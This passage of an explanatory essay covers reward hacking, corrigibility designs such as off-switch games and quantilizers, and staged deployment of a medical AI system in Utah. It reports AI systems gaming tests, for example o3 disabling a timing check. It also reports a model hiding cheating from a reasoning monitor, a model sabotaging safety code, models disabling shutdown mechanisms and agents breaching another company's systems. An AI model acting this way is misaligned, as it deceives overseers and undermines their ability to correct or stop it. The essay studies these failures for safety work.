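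That may be right for narrow groups, but broad ones could be much easier to reach. If one group contained every way of halving cancer deaths without serious harm, a capable system might find at least one route to it in half of all possible worlds. With *p* = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound falls from 4 million bits to 8 bits. The theorem is valuable because it identifies what people would still have to estimate to settle the question, namely how rare acceptable outcomes are and how far knowledge about one carries over to others.

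Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Theorem 3, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". They limit the system by having it maximise

*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from harmless baseline behaviour)

where *λ* represents optimisation pressure. However few bits an objective may carry, there is some objective of that size and some value of *λ* above zero for which the system does better than the baseline. The only requirement is that some of the baseline policies sometimes turn out better than others, so that there is something to gain by choosing among them. The proof doesn't show how to find the right objective or the right pressure, or that the gain would be large.

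*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimisation becomes harmful, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. In the drug example with heavy-tailed errors, the scores keep rising as the search widens, so they don't show where to stop. But a company that tested real benefit after each widening could notice that its drugs had stopped improving. The paper also makes the stronger claim that, by default, optimisation plausibly ends up working against people's intentions. The mathematics does not support a claim that strong, because the results depend on the tail of the error and how the error relates to the goal, and nobody has measured these for the broad objectives the paper discusses.

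### What happened when researchers increased the pressure

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI tested this on language models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the true objective cheaply. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings to serve as proxies, then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, but the score from the large reward model rose at first and then fell.

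One of their methods was to generate *n* answers and keep the one the proxy rated highest, which is the drug example in another form. They measured the distance *d* between the selected answers and the original model's usual answers, using the square root of a standard statistical measure of divergence. The true score closely followed the curve

*d*( *α* − *βd* )

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. It peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and declines from there. Larger proxy models and more training data delayed or softened the decline. People were absent from the experiment, so it shows how one model can mislead another and only indirectly what would happen with human approval.

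If the errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, quality would have kept rising instead of declining. Either the errors were heavy-tailed, meaning that some were extreme, or they depended on the quality of the answers. Kwa and colleagues later looked for heavy tails in two small open reward models. In the more realistic test, they scored 16,000 passages written by a language model, and the rewards were approximately normally distributed. This suggests that the errors have thin tails too, but the researchers think that errors and quality are probably related. This kind of training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that this safeguard also fails in theory if the errors are heavy-tailed, because a model could earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the original and being no more useful.

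Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt (2022) instead varied the capability of the system. They trained agents with flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control and blood sugar management, and changed features such as network size and training time. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one, and sometimes the change was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, the researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to help cars merge onto a motorway. Above a certain size, the network learned to hold up cars on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic fast but left the held-up cars stuck. The researchers could not have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller networks.

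These experiments used simple agents or small language models. Since 2025, researchers have found similar behaviour in leading commercial models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat in about 30% of its attempts at a set of research engineering tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and disabled the timing check. On a larger and more varied set of tasks, o3 cheated in less than 1% of attempts. A likely reason is that the model could see how METR would score the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

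In *ImpossibleBench* (2026), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini made cheating easier to count by altering the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A program that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass meant that the model had favoured the tests. GPT-5, released in 2025, passed about three-quarters of the tasks in one such set. This rate shows what a model tends to do when tests and instructions conflict, but it is little guide to how often models cheat in ordinary work, where the two usually agree.

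### Are the known cases harmless and fixable?

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking did no serious harm and that designers could usually fix them by changing the objective. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a racing game, and it learned to collect a high score without finishing the course. The developers could see the problem just by watching it play. Programmers can also protect a timing check or hide the tests from the model. If most failures are like these, reward hacking is a routine engineering problem, and forecasts of catastrophe rest on theorems whose assumptions may not hold.

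This is a good argument about failures that developers notice early and can reverse. It is weaker because the known cases are not a fair sample. People find reward hacking most easily where they can check against a correct answer, as in games and programming. Most of the cases also come from tests in which the system had little power to cause harm. One exception was in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation.

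Fixing a flawed objective can also have unexpected effects. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described training a model with a penalty whenever a second model found a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong optimisation pressure, the model continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. The penalty was itself a flawed objective, because it punished written plans to cheat rather than cheating.

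In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks could lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. It learned to cheat, and in a separate evaluation it also tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but largely stopped misbehaving elsewhere. An apparently minor flaw in the reward had serious effects, but the researchers found a way to prevent most of them.

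Medical objectives are harder to repair than programming tests because evidence of failure takes longer to appear. A developer can rerun a test in minutes after fixing it, while the CAST investigators needed months of follow-up to discover the harm. In that time, an AI system could propose thousands of treatments, all chosen with the same faulty measure.

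## Objectives that are limited, constrained or left uncertain

Designers who cannot write a complete objective can still change how a system uses an incomplete one. They can leave the system uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask. They can also stop it from searching for the highest possible score, prevent it from taking certain actions, or build a system that only answers questions. These designs all limit the damage from a flawed objective but give up some benefit.

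### Leaving the objective uncertain

Russell proposes replacing the fixed objective with an *assistance game*, in which the machine's task is to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing at the start what they are. It assigns a probability to each possible set of preferences and revises these probabilities according to what the person asks for, chooses, permits or forbids. For example, a cancer system may be uncertain whether a patient cares more about living longer or about avoiding nausea. If the answer would change the treatment, it is better for the system to ask the patient than to guess. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that training on people's ratings discourages such clarifying questions because it rewards single answers that raters like.

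Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when such a machine would let a person stop it. The machine can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for a person to approve or stop it. Suppose the plan is a treatment worth +10 to the patient with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and leaving the patient untreated is worth 0.

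| What the system does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Defers to a reviewer who is never wrong | 0.6 × 10 = +6 |
| Defers to a reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time | 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 = +1.8 |
| Defers to a reviewer who is wrong half the time | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1 |

A faultless reviewer stops only plans that would have done harm, so the system loses nothing by being stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a reviewer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the system is unsure whether the plan would do good or harm. In this example, deferring is better than switching off as long as the reviewer is wrong less than 43% of the time. A reviewer who is wrong half the time is no more reliable than a coin toss, and deferring to one is worse than switching off. The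 proof also requires the system to treat a stop as evidence about what the person wants. If it models stops as random events, it never gains by waiting.

A system has less reason to defer as it grows more confident. If further tests raise the probability that the treatment suits the patient to 0.9, acting at once is worth +7, while deferring to the reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time is worth +5.7. Above a probability of about 82%, a system that maximises expected value will not wait for this reviewer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

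If the confidence is justified, patients do better on average when the system acts. But if the true probability is still 0.6, acting is worth −2, compared with +1.8 for deferring. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can produce this false confidence. In his example, there is a 10% chance that the machine's formula for the person's preferences has the wrong sign. The machine still infers those preferences from orders, but under the faulty formula one action looks best whatever they are, so no order can change its choice. In half of these cases the person loses 50 points from the action, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. No one can gain more than 2 points in the game, so the person loses on average however well they play.

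The same thing happens when the range of preferences the machine considers is too narrow. In the model of *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a machine disobeys even a person's first order if none of the preferences it considers possible would make that order the best choice. Carey argues that a stop button should not depend on a correct model of human preferences, because it is meant for when every other safeguard has failed. Starting the machine with a wider range of possible preferences only partly answers this serious objection, because designers cannot include a preference they have not thought of.

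A system can also have good reason not to defer when it knows something the reviewer does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that deletes files by running code. Only the person knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code was written for. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. If the assistant always waits for approval, the pair averages at most 1 point. If it runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, they average 1.75. The person in this game is perfectly rational, so more careful reviewing would not help.

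If the assistant can tell the person everything it knows, the person can make every decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can sometimes make the assistant's best policy less deferential, and so can giving the person more information. A doctor who sees a one-line summary of a treatment plan may be in this position.

People can also seem less reliable than they are. A patient who cannot rank three more months of life against freedom from nausea might choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday if required to answer on a form. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that such a person will look irrational to the machine, which then has less reason to defer to that person. They recommend letting people answer that they cannot compare the options.

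Uncertainty has drawbacks even when the model is right. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the main results hold only if getting human feedback does not reduce the payoff. If waiting for the reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time delays treatment and loses 2 points, deferring is worth −0.2, and the system should switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a system more uncertain than the evidence warrants, which designers might do to guarantee deference, lowers its value to people. They found a steeper loss for systems with more actions to choose from, and a system planning cancer research would have a great many.

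Assistance games are also hard to build because designers need a model that predicts how people will respond to the machine. *AssistanceZero* describes them as a little-studied way of training assistants. It tests them on a task very different from hospital care, in which the assistant helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told what the structure is.

### Choosing from the better ordinary actions

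In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to use a flawed score without fully maximising it. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the treatment plans that oncologists write. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative frequencies. With *q* = 1 it imitates the oncologists, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser restricted to plans they might write.

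Suppose that one of 10,000 recorded plans contains a drug combination that would kill the patient, and that a flaw in the score puts this plan at the top. A maximiser chooses it every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks from the top 100 plans, so it chooses the fatal one once in 100 attempts, and a doctor drawing on the same plans would choose it once in 10,000. In general, a quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. If the base has an average cost of *C*, then

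average cost of the quantilizer ≤ *C*/*q*

As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, this holds even though the designers never wrote the cost into the score.

In the drug-screening example from the previous section, the company could pick at random from the top 10% of its 1,000 candidates instead of taking the highest scorer. If the errors in its scores are normally distributed, the scores are trustworthy and picking at random cuts the average true benefit almost in half, from 2.3 to about 1.2. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the scores are not trustworthy and picking at random triples the average benefit, from 0.4 to about 1.3.

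This protection depends on the base distribution. If one ordinary research plan in a million would lead to a cure, a quantilizer needs a *q* of around one in a million to find such a plan reliably, and it may then cause a million times the usual harm. The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. With *q* = 0.1, six decisions could make a harmful sequence a million times as common as it is among doctors. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but it assumes that costs are independent.

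Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that the guarantee also requires an upper limit on the benefits that the score leaves out. Without that limit, large hidden benefits can offset large hidden harms in the doctors' average, so a good average no longer shows that serious harm is rare. In that case, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulations where the given score differed from the true one. In one, a one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and a standard learning system leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers had a better true score than the maximising system in all three. But they clearly beat imitating people only in the robot task, and did slightly worse in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only in one of those two, a pinball game. These results support quantilizers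 as protection against a flawed score, but are weak evidence that they improve on copying people.

### Penalising side effects

Instead of limiting the choice of actions, designers can subtract a penalty for changing the world in ways the task did not call for. The system then maximises

*S*(*a*) − *λD*(*a*)

where *D* measures how far action *a* changes things compared with doing nothing, and *λ* sets the price of a change.

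Suppose a hospital asks a scheduling system to shorten waits for hip replacements. One plan saves 500 patient-weeks but adds 600 for cataract patients, whom the managers forgot to mention. Another saves 300 and adds 20. Without a penalty for lengthening other waits, the system chooses the first plan. With a penalty of *λ* per added patient-week, it chooses the second if *λ* is between about 0.35 and 15, and does nothing if *λ* is higher. The hospital therefore doesn't need a precise value of *λ*, but the second plan saves hip patients 200 fewer patient-weeks than the first.

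The calculation works only if someone has counted cataract waits, but the penalty is meant to protect things nobody listed. In 2020 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli suggested measuring how much an action changes the system's ability to pursue other goals, including randomly generated ones. Breaking a machine or using up a budget would change many such abilities at once. In a later simulated test, Turner and other colleagues found that a penalty based on a single random goal prevented many side effects with a modest loss in task performance. Russell expects similar behaviour, which he calls "minimally invasive", in assistance games, where a system that does not know how people value some part of the world has a reason to leave it alone.

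These penalties are hard to apply in medicine because a cure is supposed to have large effects. A patient who recovers may go back to work or have a child, and a simple measure of change would penalize all of that. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the system never acted, the system can even lower it by undoing the cure, for example by letting the patient die of something else. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues described this problem in 2018 and proposed comparing each step with doing nothing at that moment. Once the patient is well, letting them die then counts as a change. This removes the incentive to undo a cure, but designers still have to decide which of the cure's consequences to exempt from the penalty.

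### Ruling actions out

Some actions are bad enough that designers want to exclude them however much they would raise the score. As Zhao warned, a large penalty does not guarantee this, because other gains can outweigh it. If breaking a rule subtracts *M* points and an action has a probability *ε* of breaking it, the system takes the action whenever the gain exceeds *εM*.

Suppose an AI system sets the rate of a potassium drip, which can stop the heart if it runs too fast. A faster rate saves two hours in intensive care, worth 2 points, but has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a cardiac arrest, which carries a penalty of 1,000 points. The expected penalty is 1 point, less than the gain, so the system speeds up the drip. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points makes the expected penalty 10 points, and the system keeps the slower rate. But if it then revises its estimate of the risk to one in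 10,000, the expected penalty falls back to 1 point and it speeds up the drip again. A penalty works like a prohibition only if the designers know the largest possible gain and the smallest risk the system might calculate.

A hard constraint makes some actions unavailable, such as infusing a drug above a set rate. Hospitals already use infusion pumps with upper limits that a nurse cannot override. A weaker constraint limits how often violations occur on average, for example to one overdose per 10,000 infusions. Zhao notes that such a limit may be inadequate when a rare violation is severe. The average can also hide a higher risk to one group. If 500 of the 10,000 infusions are for children and the one permitted overdose always falls among them, their risk is one in 500.

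Instructions to stop need similar treatment. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments in which several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take precedence over a user's instructions.

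Adjusting rewards doesn't easily solve this. Benavoli and colleagues cite a proof by Elliott Thornley that a system that prefers its stop button unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. In one of Carey's 2017 examples, a large reward for shutting down makes a correctly working machine switch itself off and do nothing useful. Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a *lexicographic* ordering, in which the system first compares actions by whether they respect the stop instruction and considers the value of the task only to choose among those that do, so no amount of task value can outweigh a stop instruction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also proposes a strict order of objectives, with deference to people at the top and the task at the bottom.

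A hard constraint also rules out the good exceptions. A patient whose heart has stopped because of very low potassium may need potassium faster than the pump allows, so a doctor must be able to give it another way. Strict priority does even more harm when it applies to outcomes instead of actions. Almost every treatment has a tiny chance of killing the patient, so a system that put avoiding any such chance above everything else would treat nobody.

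The main doubt about constraints is that a capable system may get round them if doing so still earns it a better score. In one of Carey's 2017 examples, the designers hard-code a machine to obey a shutdown order. This changes the average result from a loss to a gain of 0.9 points, even though the machine still has a 10% chance of having the faulty formula. But if the machine can achieve its goal by a route where the shutdown button is out of reach, it takes that route, and the average result is a loss again.

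Designers can respond by enforcing the limit outside the system. A pump that cannot exceed a certain rate protects the patient from errors in the dosing software, provided that the software cannot reprogram the pump or persuade a nurse to attach a second one. Carey favours safeguards of this kind because checking one small component is much easier than checking a whole model of human preferences, but they protect only against dangers that someone has identified.

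### Narrow tools and systems that only answer

A more drastic option is to avoid building general agents. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that AI could become extremely capable as a collection of services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources. One service might predict protein structures, another design molecules and a third check them for toxicity. The collection could do everything a general agent does without any one part pursuing a long-term goal.

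Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and colleagues proposed a more general system, *Scientist AI*, in 2025. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability. Its developers would train it to explain observations, instead of rewarding it for pleasing people or achieving results. If researchers asked whether a new drug would slow lung scarring, it might estimate a 30% chance and identify the most informative experiment. The researchers would decide whether to run it.

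A system that only makes predictions can still cause harm. If it predicts that a patient in a coma will not recover, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the patient's death will seem to confirm the prediction. A system trained on such records would be rewarded for forecasts that came true because people believed them. Designers can instead ask the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, but they then need evidence from patients whose doctors did not act on a forecast.

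Limiting AI to answering questions loses the most benefit where people are too slow or too few to act on the answers. Automated insulin pumps read a glucose sensor and adjust the dose every few minutes, including at night. A tool that only predicted glucose would have to wake the patient to change the dose. Russell thinks that general-purpose AI would be worth far more than a collection of narrow systems, because it could carry out whole projects without many specialists to coordinate them. He estimates that using it to raise everyone in the world to a respectable standard of living would be worth $13.5 quadrillion. Even a small fraction of that would be a strong incentive to build agents.

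The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools will tend to become agents because a system that chooses its own experiments learns faster than one that waits for instructions, and its owners will outcompete more cautious rivals. People can also assemble agents from individually harmless tools. Anthropic did this in its protein design work by having a Claude model run existing design programs.

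These arguments are good reasons to expect agents, but the narrower designs can still be useful. Separate services let a person inspect results before passing them on, such as the list of molecules that goes to the toxicity check. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if the probability is too high. The agent would then be optimising against these estimates. If it tried 1,000 versions of a plan until one passed, it would tend to find one whose danger the guardrail underestimated. Limiting the number of attempts would help, but some good plans would then be permanently rejected.

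### What designers must already know

Every design requires some knowledge of what people want, but the designs differ in what the designers have to get right before the system starts work.

| Design | What designers must already know | What happens if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain objective | A range of preferences that includes the real ones, and how reliable reviewers are | The system becomes confident and ignores corrections |
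| Quantilizer | A set of ordinary actions that is safe on average and includes some good ones | It multiplies hidden harms, or finds nothing better than current practice |
| Side-effect penalty | Which changes matter, and what to compare them with | It blocks useful changes or permits harmful ones |
| Hard constraint | Which actions are unacceptable, and how to enforce the limit | It permits a danger nobody listed, or forbids a necessary exception |
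| Narrow tool | Which questions to ask, and how people will use the answers | People act on a misleading answer, or build an agent around the tool |

Hard constraints require the least knowledge of human values, because designers can forbid a lethal dose without deciding how to weigh pain against length of life. But they don't help the system choose well among the remaining doses. Assistance games address that choice but require the most knowledge, because they need a model of both what people prefer and the mistakes they make.

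Because the designs depend on different knowledge, one can compensate for errors in another. An automated insulin pump has a narrow task and a maximum dose, and the patient can switch it off. Its designers could set the maximum because doctors have been giving insulin for a century and know roughly how much is dangerous, and a sensor shows within minutes whether a dose was wrong. Nobody has a comparable list of dangerous actions for a system that plans cancer research, or a sensor that would detect its mistakes as quickly.

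## Staged deployment in medicine: stages, gates and what a gate can show

Staged deployment introduces a system to a few patients first and extends its use only as the evidence supports doing so. Designers can use it even when they cannot list every danger in advance. A *gate* is the test the system must pass before the next stage begins.

### What makes a deployment staged

A hospital that buys software to recommend insulin doses might first use it for 20 patients and have a doctor approve every dose. It might then use it for 200 patients, and later let nurses give routine doses without a doctor's approval. This counts as staged deployment if the hospital has decided beforehand which results would stop it from going further, such as more than one episode of dangerously low blood sugar among the first 20 patients.

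Without such a decision, the rollout is not staged deployment. If the hospital tries the software on one ward for six months and then buys it regardless of the results, it has run a pilot with no gate. If it adds three wards a month because it has only enough trainers for three, bad results would not slow the rollout. A one-time approval includes a test, but software that passes goes straight from no patients to all of them, and there is no plan for later evidence to change what it may do.

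Each stage can involve more patients, sicker patients, more authority for the system to act, or less review than the stage before. Software that displays a dose has less authority than software that fills in the order, and an automated pump that delivers the dose has more than either. Review can loosen from a doctor checking every dose beforehand, to a doctor checking afterwards, to spot checks.

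A system's patient group and its autonomy can change separately. It might serve thousands of patients while doctors check everything it does, or act without checks for 20 patients. If a hospital adds sicker patients in the same month that it stops checking doses, and dangerous episodes double, staff will not know which change to reverse. Zhao argues that the evidence required should rise with how immediate and irreversible an action is, so a system that controls a pump should need stronger evidence than one that only displays information.

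### Four phases borrowed from drug trials

Jacqueline You and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) proposed that health systems introduce AI in four phases modelled on drug trials. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes how this would work.

Phase 1 concerns safety, and the system does not influence anyone's care. A team tests it on old records or on live cases with its outputs hidden. The team also compares the patients in the training data with those the hospital treats, and checks whether the system does worse for some groups. For example, a team can use old notes to test a language model that looks for people eligible for a clinical trial, so that no one loses a place because of a mistake.

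Phase 2 tests efficacy, or whether the system works under good conditions. The system now receives live hospital data, but few or no staff see its output. For example, researchers testing a program that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed hid its predictions from the staff. In this phase, the team also decides which nurse, doctor or pharmacist will act on each output and sets the thresholds for later monitoring.

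Phase 3 tests effectiveness, or whether the system does better than existing care under ordinary conditions. Stanford and Mass General Brigham piloted software that drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients. They compared the quality of its notes with that of notes written by doctors, and measured whether doctors felt less burnt out.

In phase 4, staff monitor the system at full scale for harm and for drift, which is a change in patients, practice or data that makes earlier results unreliable. They update or withdraw the system if necessary.

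Tests of the AI alone cannot replace the comparison in phase 3. Software that makes mistakes in 2% of cases is an improvement if doctors make them in 4%, but not if doctors make them in 1%. The analogy with drugs is limited, because a drug company cannot sell a drug until regulators accept its results, while American hospitals can use AI they have built themselves without FDA certification. A hospital that follows the four phases may therefore be designing its own tests and judging the results itself.

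### Silent trials

A *silent trial* runs a system on live cases while hiding its outputs from care staff. A hospital might spend three months having software score every new patient's risk of collapse, then compare the scores with which patients collapsed. Because staff don't see the scores, false alarms don't harm patients during the trial.

Such a trial can reveal problems that don't show up in old records. For example, a stored blood test result may be labelled with the time a nurse drew the blood, even though the result reached the computer two hours later. Software that relies on that result might seem, when tested on old records, to warn of a collapse an hour ahead, but in real use the warning would come an hour after the collapse.

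Researchers have not agreed on how to run these trials. A 2026 scoping review in *Nature Health* found that researchers use different names and methods for the trials and mostly report statistical accuracy. Far fewer studies checked the system's outputs against what clinicians had established about the patients, or examined how staff would use the system.

A silent trial also leaves care unchanged, so it cannot show what would happen if care changed. It would not have exposed the pneumonia model's error about asthma, because those patients would still have gone to intensive care during the trial. Zhao argues more generally that a treatment policy has to be accurate for patients' conditions after it has changed their treatment. He therefore recommends following a silent trial with limited use as advice to clinicians, and then a controlled trial.

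Hiding outputs also creates an ethical problem if the system correctly identifies a patient in danger whom the staff have overlooked. The team has to decide before the trial starts when somebody will disclose an output to the staff.

### Approving changes in advance

Unlike a drug molecule, software can change every month after approval. Its maker may retrain it on new data or replace the language model it runs on, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Submitting a new application to the FDA for every significant update would be slow, so since 2022 US law has allowed *predetermined change control plans*.

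In such a plan, the maker of a medical device describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results the new version must achieve, and what risks the changes could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. A company that sells software for finding fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it every year and release a new version only if it misses no more fractures than the old one on 2,000 test images. Extending the software from adults to children would fall outside that plan and ordinarily need a new application.

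The plan works as a gate for each update, but a company can try many versions on the same 2,000 images and release the one that scores best. That version will tend to be one that happens to suit those images. Using new test images for each release would reduce this problem.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has published the terms of a staged deployment in which AI takes over a decision that the law normally reserves for clinicians. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant regulator can together suspend state rules for one company for up to 12 months to collect evidence. In October 2025, the office signed an agreement with the telehealth company Doctronic to let an AI system renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written.

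Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for renewing a prescription with Doctronic's software. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network with records of dispensed medicines. It then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has side effects, and asks about other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the request to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

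Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that a company founder called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The study is weak evidence for that claim because it measured agreement with doctors. It also covered urgent care, where patients usually have a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on how a long-standing illness has changed.

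The system can renew about 190 medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists the exclusions as controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, since the system can renew metformin, several statins and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. The same memorandum mentions kidney tests for people on metformin, liver tests for people on statins, and thyroid tests as reasons why a prescriber benefits from seeing a full medical record.

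Under the signed agreement, a doctor would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Doctors would then check between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. In January, Becker's Hospital Review described a stricter gate, which required 250 reviewed prescriptions in each class of medicine. The state has since adopted that version. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, once it has reached 250 prescriptions and the office has approved the move.

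The agreement also lists three measures for the first gate: the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy successfully. It sets no pass marks, so officials must decide whether the results are good enough after seeing them. Measuring the approval rate is also risky, because if the state ever demanded a high one, the company could meet the target by sending fewer doubtful cases to doctors. The office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by doing this.

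### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a prescriber has to adjust doses and look for side effects and interactions. Without that review, they wrote, patients could remain on outdated treatment for months or years.

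The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They said the programme was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care", invited the board to review the data and reminded it that its role was advisory.

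This was a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it did not answer the board's main objection, which was to renewals that no doctor has assessed. Those renewals would begin in the next phase.

The May memorandum addresses that objection more directly. It notes that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. Busy clinics also approve many requests with little individual review. Failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, so making renewals harder can also harm patients. But the memorandum concedes that a full medical record is most useful in chronic illness, which is what the programme covers.

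The office considered making access to that record a condition of renewal. It decided against this partly because, by one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and they are among the people the programme might help most. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note why some decline both.

The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, one of the two drugs that raised the death rate among heart attack survivors in the CAST trial. Clinicians had reviewed the original list and removed several riskier drugs, but they left flecainide on it. The office later removed it, along with butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache tablets. Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards, who already knew flecainide's risks, had made the case against it. A count of successful renewals would probably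 not have revealed the problem, because so few people take the drug.

### The first five months of data

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those. The AI passed the other 28% to a doctor, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. The table shows these results per 1,000 requests.

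| What the AI did | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65, wanting more information |
| Passed the request to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87, finding it overcautious |

The 65 matter most, because in the next phase the pharmacy would receive such renewals before any doctor saw them. Many were probably not dangerous; the reviewing doctors wanted further information, such as a laboratory result, before approving them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, in an update about three months after launch, says that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that Doctronic had rated every disagreement from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible vulnerabilities, though the office judged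 that the safeguards would protect typical users.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, adds that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, some of the 9% disagreement reflects ordinary differences of opinion. But TechTarget doesn't give the number of cases, and 91% agreement in 100 cases would be much weaker evidence than 91% in 5,000.

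How often the doctors agreed with the AI is also a proxy. They based their judgements on information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask a patient about fainting, they might miss the problem too. None of the benchmarks in the agreement compares these patients' health with that of people who renew in the usual way. The three-month update acknowledged that the office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

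Utah's published documents contain no sign that AI has renewed prescriptions without doctors, although news reports in January described it doing so. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors still reviewed every renewal and that the company expected to automate renewals fully soon. In late October, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still named no medication group that had left full review, and it said it would have to decide on any continuation past that month.

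### From renewals to first prescriptions

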